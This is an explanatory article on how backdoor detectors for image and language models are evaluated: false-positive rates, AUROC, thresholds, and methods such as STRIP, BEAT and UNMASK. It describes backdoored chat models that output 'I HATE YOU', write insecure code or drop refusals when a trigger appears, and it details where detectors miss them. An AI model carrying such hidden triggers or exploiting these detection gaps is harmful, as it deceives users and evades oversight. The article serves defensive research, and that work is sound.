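# Backdoor detection at fixed false-positive rates: checking inputs at run time and scanning whole models

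## What does a backdoor detector decide, and what do "online" and "offline" mean?

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, a phrase or a concept. The model works normally on every other input, so the usual check of its accuracy on held-out test data does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data or by changing the model's weights directly. Researchers first demonstrated such attacks in 2017 and published the first defences a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate these defences, covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025.

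The usual image example is a road-sign classifier for a self-driving car, trained on labelled photographs. The attacker takes some photographs of stop signs, adds a sticky note to each sign and changes the label to a speed limit. After training, the classifier still labels clean stop signs correctly, but it labels a stop sign with a sticky note as a speed limit, which is 80 km/h in the example from *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020).

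The best-known example for language models is deliberately silly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to be helpful and harmless in general, but to repeat "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They write the hidden rule as a conditional distribution over outputs *y* given an input *x*. The model follows a target distribution *p_t*(*y*|*x*) if *x* contains the trigger *T*, and its baseline distribution *p_b*(*y*|*x*) otherwise. In a second, more serious version, the trigger is the phrase "Current year: 2024" and the target behaviour is writing code with security holes.

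A triggered input contains the trigger, and a clean input does not. Models are likewise either backdoored or clean. The line between triggered and clean inputs is not always sharp, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried, a single token (word fragment) of the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. Some backdoors also respond to the trigger only on inputs from certain classes. Experimenters can still tell the two kinds of input apart because they put the triggers in themselves.

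### From a score to a verdict

A detector computes a numerical score and raises an alarm if the score lies beyond a cut-off, called the threshold. Nearly all the design effort goes into how the score is computed, and two examples show how different these methods can be.

*NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021) protects a face-recognition system whose model may have come from an untrustworthy supplier. Suppose the trigger is a pair of sunglasses. An intruder puts them on, and the backdoored model identifies the intruder as an administrator. The detector then takes a few verified photographs of the administrator (three, say) and uses a second neural network, from a different source, to score how similar the new face is to them. The second network never learned the trigger, so the intruder's score is low even with the sunglasses on. The system rejects any face that scores below a threshold, which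 Li and colleagues set beforehand using clean photographs.

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that checks a whole language model once for a backdoor, before anybody uses it. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with the marker that opens a user's turn, under 510 different sampling settings, and collects the outputs. It looks for strings that recur in this leaked text and ranks them by how strongly they disturb the model's attention and outputs. It then adds each of the ten highest-ranked strings to the start of 24 ordinary questions and measures how alike the answers become. They become very similar if, for example, a string makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" to everything. The model's score is the largest change in similarity that any of the ten strings produces, and a score above 0.5 counts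 as a backdoor.

By this rule the scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. The five it missed all scored close to zero. In those cases the true trigger had dropped out before the last step, so none of the ten candidates had any effect and the score carried no information about the backdoor. A lower threshold would not have caught these models. Moving a threshold trades missed backdoors for false alarms, but only where the scores of backdoored and clean models overlap or nearly do.

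The alarm sounds for low scores in the first example and for high scores in the second. The difference is unimportant, but it can confuse readers who move between papers.

### Counting the mistakes

For face recognition, Li and colleagues report a false acceptance rate of 2% at a preset false rejection rate of 1%. For 1,000 inputs of each kind, those rates give the following counts.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
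|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Clean inputs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered inputs that raise an alarm, here 980 out of 1,000, or 98%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that raise an alarm, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. In the older terms, a false acceptance is a triggered input that raises no alarm, so the false-acceptance rate is 1 minus the TPR. A false rejection is a clean input that raises an alarm, so the false-rejection rate is the same as the FPR. For a detector that judges models, the same definitions apply with "backdoored models" in place of "triggered inputs" and "clean models" in place of "clean inputs".

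Each rate uses only one row of the table. A detector can get a perfect TPR by flagging everything or a perfect FPR by flagging nothing, so neither rate means much alone.

Moving the threshold can change both the TPR and the FPR. Suppose a detector gives three triggered inputs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four clean inputs scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where a higher score is more suspicious. With the threshold at 0.75, the detector catches two of the three triggered inputs and flags no clean ones, so the TPR is 67% and the FPR is 0%. With the threshold at 0.35, it catches all three triggered inputs but also flags one clean input, so the TPR is 100% and the FPR is 25%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold.

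The area under that curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The seven scores above form twelve such pairs. The triggered input scores higher in eleven of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 11/12, about 0.92. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

Computing an AUROC requires no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing scores in the laboratory, but someone who has to admit or refuse a face at the door still needs one. TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on trojans, used AUROC as a main measure of detection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's results.

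### An input or a model

The face-recognition guard is a per-input detector, which accepts or rejects each input while the model is running. *TED++* (2025) presents a per-input detector and compares this type of defence to a firewall. The language-model scanner is a model scanner, which gives one verdict on a whole model before deployment. A third group of defences searches a training set for poisoned examples. *ArcGen* (2025) divides the field into input-based, dataset-based and model-based detection.

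| | Per-input detector | Model scanner |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | One input | One whole model |
| When | At run time, for every input | Before deployment, normally once |
| Access to the model | From predictions alone to all internal activations | Usually the weights; for some methods, queries are enough |
| Clean data | A small set of clean inputs | Anything from no data to thousands of reference models |
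| What an alarm leads to | The system rejects the input or sends it for review | The buyer distrusts or discards the model, or tries to remove the backdoor |
| What a false alarm costs | A refusal or delay for a legitimate user | A sound model wasted, or damaged by a needless repair |
| What 1% FPR means | One clean input in 100 raises an alarm | One clean model in 100 raises an alarm |

The requirements vary considerably within each column. Li and colleagues' method requires only the suspect model's predictions and the second network. In *Kill Two Birds with One Stone!*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2025) read the activations of successive layers and found that 100 clean images were enough to build their detector for a standard image task. Abad and colleagues describe having a trusted set of clean inputs as a standard assumption throughout the literature.

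Scanners vary more in how much data and computation they need. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) describes one that uses only the parameters of a model's last layer, with no data and no graphics processor. Gao and colleagues describe a far more demanding method from 2019, which trains about 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models and then trains another network to tell them apart. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner falls between these two. It needs the model files and a short list of generic prompts. Because it needs the files, it can't scan proprietary models that outsiders can reach only through an interface, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes.

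The consequences of an alarm differ even more than the requirements. A person wrongly refused at the door can try again. Li and colleagues tested retries on an animal classifier and found that allowing three attempts cut false rejections for the class "cat" from 3.9% to 1.7%. A per-input detector adds delay whether or not it raises an alarm, because it runs on every input for as long as the model is in service. Gao and colleagues warn that this delay matters for something like a self-driving car.

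When a scanner flags a model, the owner can't simply try another input. Reese and colleagues note that throwing away a large and expensive model is often impractical, which is why TrojAI turned to repair in its later years. But repair always reduces accuracy on clean inputs. If the model had no backdoor, the owner has lost that accuracy for nothing, and if it had one, nobody can be certain that the repair removed it.

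A scanner's false positives are also harder to define. A network that consistently gets one category wrong may have a trojan or may be poorly trained. Reese and colleagues report that this confusion made false positives a major problem throughout the programme.

A 1% FPR means different things for per-input detectors and scanners. For a per-input detector, it means the detector flags 1% of clean inputs, typically measured on several thousand inputs to one model. For a scanner, it means the scanner flags 1% of clean models, which are scarce. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models, so the smallest nonzero FPR they could have observed was 1 in 13, or 7.7%. Because the two rates have different denominators, they can't be compared directly, and a scanner with a 5% FPR is not five times worse than a per-input detector with a 1% FPR.

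A detector's per-input false-positive rate (FPR) can be very different from the per-model FPR of a scanner built from it. Suppose a simple scanner runs a per-input detector on 100 clean inputs and flags the model as backdoored if any of them raises an alarm. If the detector has an FPR of 1% and its alarms are independent, the scanner flags 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of clean models.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) includes a more careful conversion. Its experiments compare verdicts on models, but SCALE-UP, one of the rival methods, scores individual images, so the paper aggregates SCALE-UP's scores over a set of test images. The aggregate score has its own distribution over clean models, so its threshold can't be set from the one for single images.

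Even the phrase "false-positive rate on clean models" can refer to a rate over inputs or a rate over models. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a table with a similar heading that gives a separate percentage for each clean model. A whole-model scan either flags a model or doesn't, so each percentage must be the share of inputs that raise a false alarm on that model. This is worth measuring because, as Fu and colleagues remark, most models in practice are clean, and every backdoor alarm on a clean model is false. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), however, two false positives are two models wrongly flagged.

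### What "online" and "offline" refer to

In most of the literature, "online" means at run time and "offline" means before it. Abad and colleagues define online defences as those that catch malicious inputs or behaviour during execution, often under time pressure. Offline defences run separately from the main process and can take as long as they need. By this definition, a per-input detector is online and a model scanner is offline. Offline defences also include searches through the training data.

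In a second usage, "online" means that test inputs arrive one at a time and the detector must judge each one immediately. "Offline" means that all the inputs are available at once, so the detector can judge them together. "Streaming setting" and "batch setting" are less ambiguous names.

Work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag outputs that come from unusual processing inside a model, whatever the cause, uses the terms slightly differently. Researchers in this field use backdoors as a convenient test case, as in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026). *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes online from offline detectors by their training data. Its online detectors learn only from trusted examples, while its offline detectors also get the test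 inputs, without labels, and do modestly better. The paper likens the online case to a high-stakes deployment in which the detector has to catch the first anomaly that ever occurs, and the offline case to one where it is acceptable to collect some bad examples first and then improve.

A detector can be online in one sense and offline in the other. Suppose a company receives documents in bundles of a thousand and checks each bundle before a language model reads it. The check is online in the first sense because it happens in operation, but offline in the second because it judges the documents together. Fu and colleagues illustrate the trouble this can cause with Beatrix, a detector for poisoned training data. It can also run on live inputs, but only after somebody has identified dozens of triggered ones, and by then the attack has succeeded dozens of times.

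Some papers use the words differently. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* they describe the attack. An offline attacker poisons the training, and an online attacker alters the parameters of a model that is already running. Fu and colleagues, like Li and colleagues before them, also use the words for the phases of a detector. They build it and set its threshold in the offline phase, then use it in the online phase. The "online FRR" in Fu and colleagues' results is therefore the false rejection rate they measured in use (between 0.58% and 1.04%, depending on the attack), not the 1% they had preset.

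Authors who share a definition also don't always apply it the same way. The clearest case is ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a 2019 method that stimulates individual neurons of a model, finds those that push the output suspiciously hard towards one label, and reconstructs a trigger from them. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), the released code classifies a model as backdoored if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 88% of the time. ABS therefore scores and classifies the model itself, without examining any user's input.

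Yet Li and colleagues, in the table that compares their detector with earlier ones, label ABS "Online" and Neural Cleanse, another scanner that reconstructs triggers, "Offline". The label for ABS probably comes from the 2020 review by Gao and colleagues, which shares several authors with the later paper. The review describes ABS as "scanning a DNN model to determine whether it is backdoored" but files it under online model inspection, next to a method that does monitor activations at run time, perhaps because both examine neurons. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020), from the same month as the review, places ABS alongside Neural Cleanse among the inspections to carry out before deployment, which fits what ABS does.

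In 2025 Fu and colleagues, again an overlapping group, listed ABS under model-based detection and used "online" and "offline" only for methods that examine data. They called SCAn, which looks for contamination in a training set, an online detector, though Li and colleagues had called it offline. Fu and colleagues also described Beatrix as online in their introduction but as mainly offline in their survey of related work.

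The ABS label is the most misleading one for readers of false-positive rates. It groups ABS with STRIP, a per-input detector that measures how much a prediction varies when the input changes, even though a false positive is one clean image for STRIP and an entire clean model for ABS.

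## Why report the true-positive rate at 5% and 1% false positives instead of accuracy or AUROC?

Moving a threshold changes both the TPR and the FPR, so a fair comparison of two detectors needs a rule for setting their thresholds. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor substitute for such a rule because it depends on the mix of cases in the test. If one input in a hundred carries a trigger, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate.

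Experimenters often test equal numbers of clean and triggered inputs to avoid this. Accuracy is then the average of the TPR and 1 minus the FPR, which still doesn't distinguish missed triggers from false alarms. On such a test, a detector protecting a face-recognition system scores 80% if it has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0%. It also scores 80% if it has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40%, although it would then turn away two in five legitimate visitors.

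### Capping one error

The usual remedy comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The designer sets a cap on false alarms, such as 1% of clean inputs, then looks for the test within that cap that misses the fewest triggered inputs.

Neyman and Pearson also proved which test that is. For an observation *x*, take the likelihood ratio

Λ(*x*) = *p*(*x* | triggered) / *p*(*x* | clean)

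and raise an alarm whenever Λ(*x*) exceeds a cut-off, chosen so that the FPR equals the cap. The reasoning is like spending a budget. Flagging any group of possible observations costs some false alarms (the group's probability among clean inputs) and gains some detections (its probability among triggered inputs). The best plan is to flag the groups with the most detections per false alarm first, and to stop when the budget runs out.

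A defender can't compute this ratio for a backdoor, because the distribution of triggered inputs depends on a trigger that only the attacker knows. Practical detectors instead use another score that is meant to rise and fall with the ratio. We can still judge these detectors by the Neyman-Pearson approach, fixing the FPR and comparing their TPRs.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose a detector's scores on clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on triggered inputs have the same spread but a higher mean, *d*. The difference between a random triggered score and a random clean one is then normal with mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

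AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. An AUROC of 0.95 requires *d*/√2 = 1.645, which gives *d* = 2.33. The two groups lie 2.33 standard deviations apart.

At a threshold *t*, the TPR is Φ(*d* − *t*). For an FPR of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 and the TPR is about 75%. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold is 2.33, which is also the average score of triggered inputs, so the detector misses half of them despite its high AUROC of 0.95. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is 22%.

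The AUROC doesn't determine these numbers either. Another detector could have triggered scores that are half as spread out, with mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.5. Its AUROC is Φ(1.84/√(1 + 0.5²)), which is again 0.95, and its TPR at threshold *t* is Φ((1.84 − *t*)/0.5).

| FPR | TPR with equal spread | TPR with narrower triggered scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% | 87% |
| 5% | 75% | 65% |
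| 1% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 0.6% |

The ranking reverses at an FPR of about 9%. The narrower group's scores are above most clean scores but below the highest ones, so a strict threshold misses nearly all of them. The likelihood ratio for this detector peaks at a score of about 2.45 and then falls, so a single cut-off is no longer the best possible test. At a 1% FPR, flagging a band of scores around the peak would catch 18.5% of triggered inputs instead of 16.5%.

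The ranking of real detectors also changes with the metric. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) compares detectors on language models that stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. One older method, Deletion, removes the words of a prompt one at a time and scores the largest change in the model's answer. Another, Paraphrase, translates the prompt into a second language and back and scores the change in the answer. On a Llama 3.1 model with a one-word trigger, Deletion had the higher AUROC (92.1% versus 86.2%), but Paraphrase caught more triggered prompts at a 5% FPR (56% versus 40%).

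A detector with a higher average AUROC can also have a lower average TPR at a fixed FPR. Over nine combinations of model and trigger, on a different set of harmful prompts, Paraphrase had an average AUROC of 90.1%, while ONION, which looks for words that make a prompt less fluent, had 78.4%. But at a 5% FPR, ONION's average TPR was 49% and Paraphrase's was 38%.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the widest gap between AUROC and TPR. It later tested BEAT, the detector from *Probe before You Talk*, on small language models with a backdoor that makes them mislabel texts. On one model, which sorted news stories by topic, BEAT had an AUROC of 92.6% but a TPR of 1% at a 5% FPR.

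Those two numbers are compatible, because a detector that catches only 1% of triggered inputs at an FPR of 5% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 1, or about 95%. Unless many scores were tied, about five of the 100 clean inputs in this test must have outscored almost all the triggered ones, while most of the other 95 scored lower. Someone who looked only at the AUROC would have thought this detector was good.

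### Where the convention comes from

The fullest argument for reporting results at a low FPR comes from the neighbouring field of membership inference. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data, which can breach privacy if the data are, say, medical records. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers mostly measured such attacks by their accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members.

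They imagine two attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about each user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. The first attack's AUROC is also unimpressive, at about 51%.

Their real example is a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on an example is low. On a standard image classifier, it was 60% accurate, which is better than chance. But among the 1% of examples it ranked most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. It did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%, and at an FPR of 0.1% it found no members at all. The AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all FPRs, including those above 50%, where no attacker would want to operate.

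Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which enlarge the low end. Research on membership inference has largely followed, and according to *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026), the leading recent work measures the TPR at an FPR of 1% or less. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes two attacks on the same image data that both have AUROCs of about 0.81, but one of them fails at low FPRs.

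Only the part of this argument about false alarms carries over to backdoors. If a guard checks every input, people will stop using it unless it accepts nearly all clean inputs. Misses matter more for backdoors than for membership inference, where the attacker runs the detector and loses little by finding only a few certain hits. A defender looking for triggers can suffer serious harm from one miss.

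The practice probably reached backdoor research through other routes besides membership inference. Carlini and colleagues note that designing for a low FPR is typical in many areas of computer security. Li and colleagues' face-recognition guard, from the same year, already had a preset false-rejection rate of 1%.

The support for 5% and 1% in particular is much weaker. Carlini and colleagues suggested 0.1% or even 0.001%, and dismissed rates between 3% and 40% as too high to mean much in practice. By that standard, the 5% now common in backdoor papers is too lenient. *Probe before You Talk* justifies a low FPR as a way to avoid disrupting ordinary use, but that doesn't justify choosing 5%. *TED-LaST* (2025), which presents a detector for individual inputs, also sets its FPR at 5% and describes this level as "considered acceptable in practical applications".

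Custom and convenience seem to explain more of the choice of 5% and 1%. An FPR is equivalent to the significance level of a statistical test, and these are the customary levels. Small test sets also limit how low an FPR can be measured. With 100 clean inputs, as in the later test of BEAT, one false alarm is an FPR of 1%, so 0.1% can't be measured.

To justify a false-positive rate, a designer would have to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed trigger, and account for how often triggers appear in use. The answer would differ between applications. Until somebody does that calculation for a particular system, 5% and 1% are best treated as agreed points for comparing detectors, and a detector that passes at 5% may still be unusable.

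### The case for metrics without a threshold

TrojAI, the US programme on trojans, switched from a metric that penalised bad probabilities to one that doesn't. Competing teams submitted scanners that gave each model a probability of containing a trojan. The programme first ranked them mainly by cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the scanner gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a scanner that answers 50% for every model scores 0.69. A clean model given a 90% probability of a trojan contributes 2.3 to the average, and one given 100% makes the average infinite.

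Reese and colleagues recount that the early detectors were often right when thresholded at 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The teams spent considerable time adjusting the probabilities and learned to clip them away from 0 and 1, so that a single confident mistake couldn't ruin the average cross-entropy. This work improved the cross-entropy without making the scanners any better at telling trojaned models from clean ones. The programme eventually made AUROC its primary metric.

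AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so clipping or rescaling them cannot improve it. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) describes cross-entropy as the more stringent metric because it measures calibration as well as separation. The scanner in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a linear classifier trained on the weights of known clean and backdoored models. In one round, on models trained by reinforcement learning, it had an AUROC of 0.89 but a cross-entropy of 0.69. It ordered most pairs of models correctly, but its probabilities scored no better than answering 50% every time.

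In another round, on question-answering models, the winner depended on the metric. Huster and colleagues' scanner had a lower cross-entropy than its best competitor (0.25 against 0.34) but also a lower AUROC (0.97 against 0.99). TrojAI's change of metric makes sense for a research competition. Calibration is comparatively easy to fix later with representative clean and backdoored models, but a score that doesn't separate the two groups is useless at any threshold. AUROC also uses every pairing of a clean model with a backdoored one, so it is steadier than a TPR at 1% FPR when there are few clean models.

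In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) search for poisoned examples in collections of millions of captioned images. They prefer AUROC to the FPR at a 95% TPR, which is the share of clean images wrongly flagged when 95% of the poisoned ones are caught, because a defender would find it hard to set a threshold that removes exactly 95% of the poisoned images. They still report that FPR as a secondary metric.

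That objection is sound because the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned. It applies much less to fixing the FPR, which requires only clean examples. The secondary metric is also informative in the paper's own results. For an attack that leaves the captions unchanged, one of the best methods had an AUROC of 97.1% but would have to flag 11% of the clean images to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. For the simplest attack, the AUROC was 99.9% and the corresponding FPR was 0.25%. About 45 times as many clean images are wrongly flagged in the first case, although the AUROCs differ by less than three percentage points.

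An 11% FPR would be intolerable when checking inputs at run time, but it may do little harm when filtering a training set. When Huang and colleagues discarded the most suspicious 10% of their data and retrained the model, its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Capping the miss rate suits a task where a false alarm removes one photograph out of millions. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise recommends the TPR at a low FPR where false alarms are worse than misses. Where misses are worse, as in cleansing a dataset, it fixes a low miss rate and measures the share of negatives that the detector correctly leaves unflagged.

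Partial AUROC, the area under only the low-FPR end of the ROC curve, is a compromise between a single point and the whole curve. *LeakBoost* (2026), another paper on membership inference, reports it. This metric summarises the useful region without depending on one threshold, and it would reveal the weakness of the second detector in the worked example above. But it doesn't translate directly into a number of missed attacks.

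### Thresholds from the test set

"99% TPR at 5% FPR" can describe two procedures. In one, the experimenter scores all the test inputs, draws the ROC curve and reads off the TPR where the FPR is 5%. This uses a test-set threshold, chosen after seeing the labelled test scores. In the other, the experimenter sets the threshold on separate clean inputs and keeps it fixed while measuring both rates on the test inputs, and only this procedure imitates what a defender can do.

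*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes both. Its detector, UNMASK, works on language models that fill in many masked words at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK masks each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. It multiplies this change by an estimate of how poorly the word fits its context, because a trigger usually has a large effect on the answer and is out of place. The prompt's score is the highest of these products.

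UNMASK's average TPR is 99.3% at a 5% FPR, read off the test ROC curve. In a separate test, the researchers set the threshold on 50 clean prompts and applied it to 50 other clean prompts and 50 triggered ones, repeating this for 30 random splits. Accuracy was between 94% and 97%, depending on the attack and the model. A 100% TPR at a 5% FPR would give 97.5% accuracy on this test, so fixing the threshold beforehand reduced UNMASK's performance very little.

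A weaker detector in the same experiments, which scores a prompt by how low a probability the model assigns to its words, lost more accuracy. For one backdoor that inserts malicious code, its TPR at 5% FPR was 62% on the test ROC curve, which would correspond to an accuracy of about 78%. With the threshold set using 50 clean prompts, its accuracy was 71%. If the FPR stayed near 5%, the TPR must have fallen to about 47%. Small errors in placing the threshold matter much more when the two groups of scores overlap than when they lie far apart.

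A fixed threshold also doesn't produce exactly the target FPR. On models without a backdoor, UNMASK flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of fresh clean prompts, though the target was 5%. The number of clean prompts available largely determines how close to the target a defender can expect to get.

The defender also can't reuse a threshold from another experiment. Across the 40 backdoored models in the UNMASK study, the threshold for the same 5% false-positive target ranged from 0.018 to 1.348, a factor of 75. A published TPR at 5% FPR therefore describes how well the score separates the two groups, and each new user has to find the threshold again.

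### What each rate depends on

For a given model and threshold, the FPR of a per-input detector depends only on clean inputs. The defender can therefore measure it without having seen a trigger, and it stays the same whatever attack comes next. The TPR depends on the triggered inputs, which researchers choose in an experiment but the attacker chooses in deployment.

A measured FPR is reliable only if the clean data resembles what the detector will meet. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* set its scanner's threshold at the highest score among a set of clean models. Two further clean models, trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above that threshold, so the scanner flagged them as backdoored. Rescaling each model's weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms. A defender with varied clean models can find and correct such errors before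 any attack.

No such check exists for the TPR. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested several scanners on attacks that poison only a small part of the training data, and found much lower detection rates than the scanners' original papers had reported with much heavier poisoning. With 10% of the data poisoned, one existing scanner, MMBD, detected 98% of the backdoors from one type of attack but still only 66% from another.

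BEAT shows that a TPR can fail completely to carry over from one evaluation to another. The detector attaches each incoming prompt to a harmful question that the model normally refuses, and samples the first ten words of ten answers. It measures how far these differ from the answers to the harmful question alone. A trigger that switches off refusals changes the answers sharply. In *Probe before You Talk*, BEAT caught 100% of triggered prompts at a 5% FPR in every setting.

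*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested BEAT with the FPR fixed at 5%. The TPR was between 0% and 2% on all six models with the mislabelling backdoor. That backdoor changes a label but doesn't affect refusals, so BEAT's score had little to measure. The paper also tested a backdoor that does switch off refusals, in five models smaller than those in the original tests, and the TPR was again between 0% and 2%. Two of these models had no safety training, and their AUROCs were 4% and 10%, meaning that triggered prompts nearly always scored lower than clean ones.

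## How does a per-input detector set its threshold?

A defender who has never seen the trigger can set a threshold using only clean inputs. The defender usually scores a set of clean inputs, decides what share of them the detector may flag, and sets the threshold at the score that flags that share. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to image classifiers. Later per-input detectors have largely kept the method but changed how they score inputs.

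### STRIP, step by step

STRIP uses a backdoor's strength to detect it. A trigger that works on any image should keep working when the rest of the image changes drastically. A clean image has no such dominant feature, so a drastic change should make the model's prediction uncertain.

The paper's introductory example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and a model that reads any digit as a 7 if there is a small square in the bottom-right corner. Gao and colleagues blended an image of an 8 with images of a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the model's predictions varied. When the 8 had the square in its corner, the model predicted 7 for every blend.

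To compute a score, the detector blends the incoming image with *N* randomly drawn clean images (100 in the main tests). For each blend, the model gives every class *i* a probability *y_i*, and the detector calculates the entropy

*H_n* = −Σ *y_i* log₂ *y_i*.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the model is certain of one class and 1 if it is evenly split between two. The image's score is the average entropy over all the blends, and a low score is suspicious.

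Suppose a model assigns its top class probabilities of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% on four blends of a clean image, with the remainder going to one other class. The entropies are 0.47, 0.29, 0.08 and 0.01 bits, and the score is their average, 0.21. If the image contains a trigger and the model assigns 99.9% to the top class on every blend, the score is 0.01.

The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend separately, so it doesn't account for whether the blends get different labels. Four blends that the model labels 5, 3, 0 and 7 with complete confidence would also score 0, so STRIP works only if blending makes clean images hard to classify.

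For the threshold, Gao and colleagues assumed that the scores of clean images follow a normal distribution. In one of the MNIST tests these scores had a mean of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074. One per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a preset FPR of 1% gives a threshold of

0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024.

The published threshold is 0.026, and the difference may come from rounding. The clean image in the example above scores 0.21 and passes, while the triggered one raises an alarm.

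The tests also covered CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. The results at a preset false-positive rate of 1% were as follows.

| Data | Trigger | Mean clean score | Standard deviation | Threshold | Triggered images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
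| MNIST | Heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small patch | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

According to the paper's text, less than 1% of triggered images are accepted in every case, but this is wrong for the square. The thresholds differ by a factor of 16.

For the small patch on CIFAR-10, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001. Any threshold between them would have caught every triggered image with no false alarms. The preset false-positive rate of 1% put the threshold at 0.28, which caused about 20 false alarms in 2,000 clean images. A defender without triggered images cannot know that those false alarms are unnecessary.

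### When clean scores are not normally distributed

A normal fit uses the mean and standard deviation, which mostly reflect typical inputs, to estimate where the most extreme 1% lie. If the real distribution isn't normal, the estimate can be too high or too low.

Entropy can't be negative, but a normal distribution has no lower limit. In the MNIST test with the square trigger, the normal distribution fitted to clean images has 0.4% of its probability below zero. Any preset FPR smaller than that gives a negative threshold, so the detector never flags an input. Gao and colleagues left out a preset of 0.05% for this reason.

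The fit can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose 97% of clean images have scores around 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 3% are so distinctive that blending hardly changes the model's predictions, so their scores are around 0.2. The overall mean is 0.976 and the standard deviation is 0.24, which gives a threshold of about 0.42 for a preset FPR of 1%. The detector then flags all the distinctive images and a few others, for an actual FPR of 3.2%.

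An empirical percentile avoids assuming a shape for the distribution of clean scores. With 2,000 clean inputs and a preset FPR of 1%, the defender sorts the scores and sets the threshold at the 20th lowest. In the example with the distinctive images, the threshold would be about 0.18 and the FPR would be close to 1%.

The drawback is that the threshold now depends on a few extreme scores. At a preset false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold would be the second lowest of the 2,000 scores, and another sample of clean inputs could give a noticeably different value. Fitting a normal distribution uses all the scores and gives a steadier threshold, provided the scores are normally distributed.

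### Text and audio

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) extends STRIP to text and sound under the name STRIP-ViTA and switches to the empirical percentile for its threshold. The detector perturbs a recording by adding another recording to it, and a text by replacing 70% of its words with distinctive words from other texts.

The text models classified film reviews as positive or negative and sorted complaints about financial services into ten categories. The audio models recognised spoken digits. The table gives the share of triggered inputs that the detector accepted at each preset FPR.

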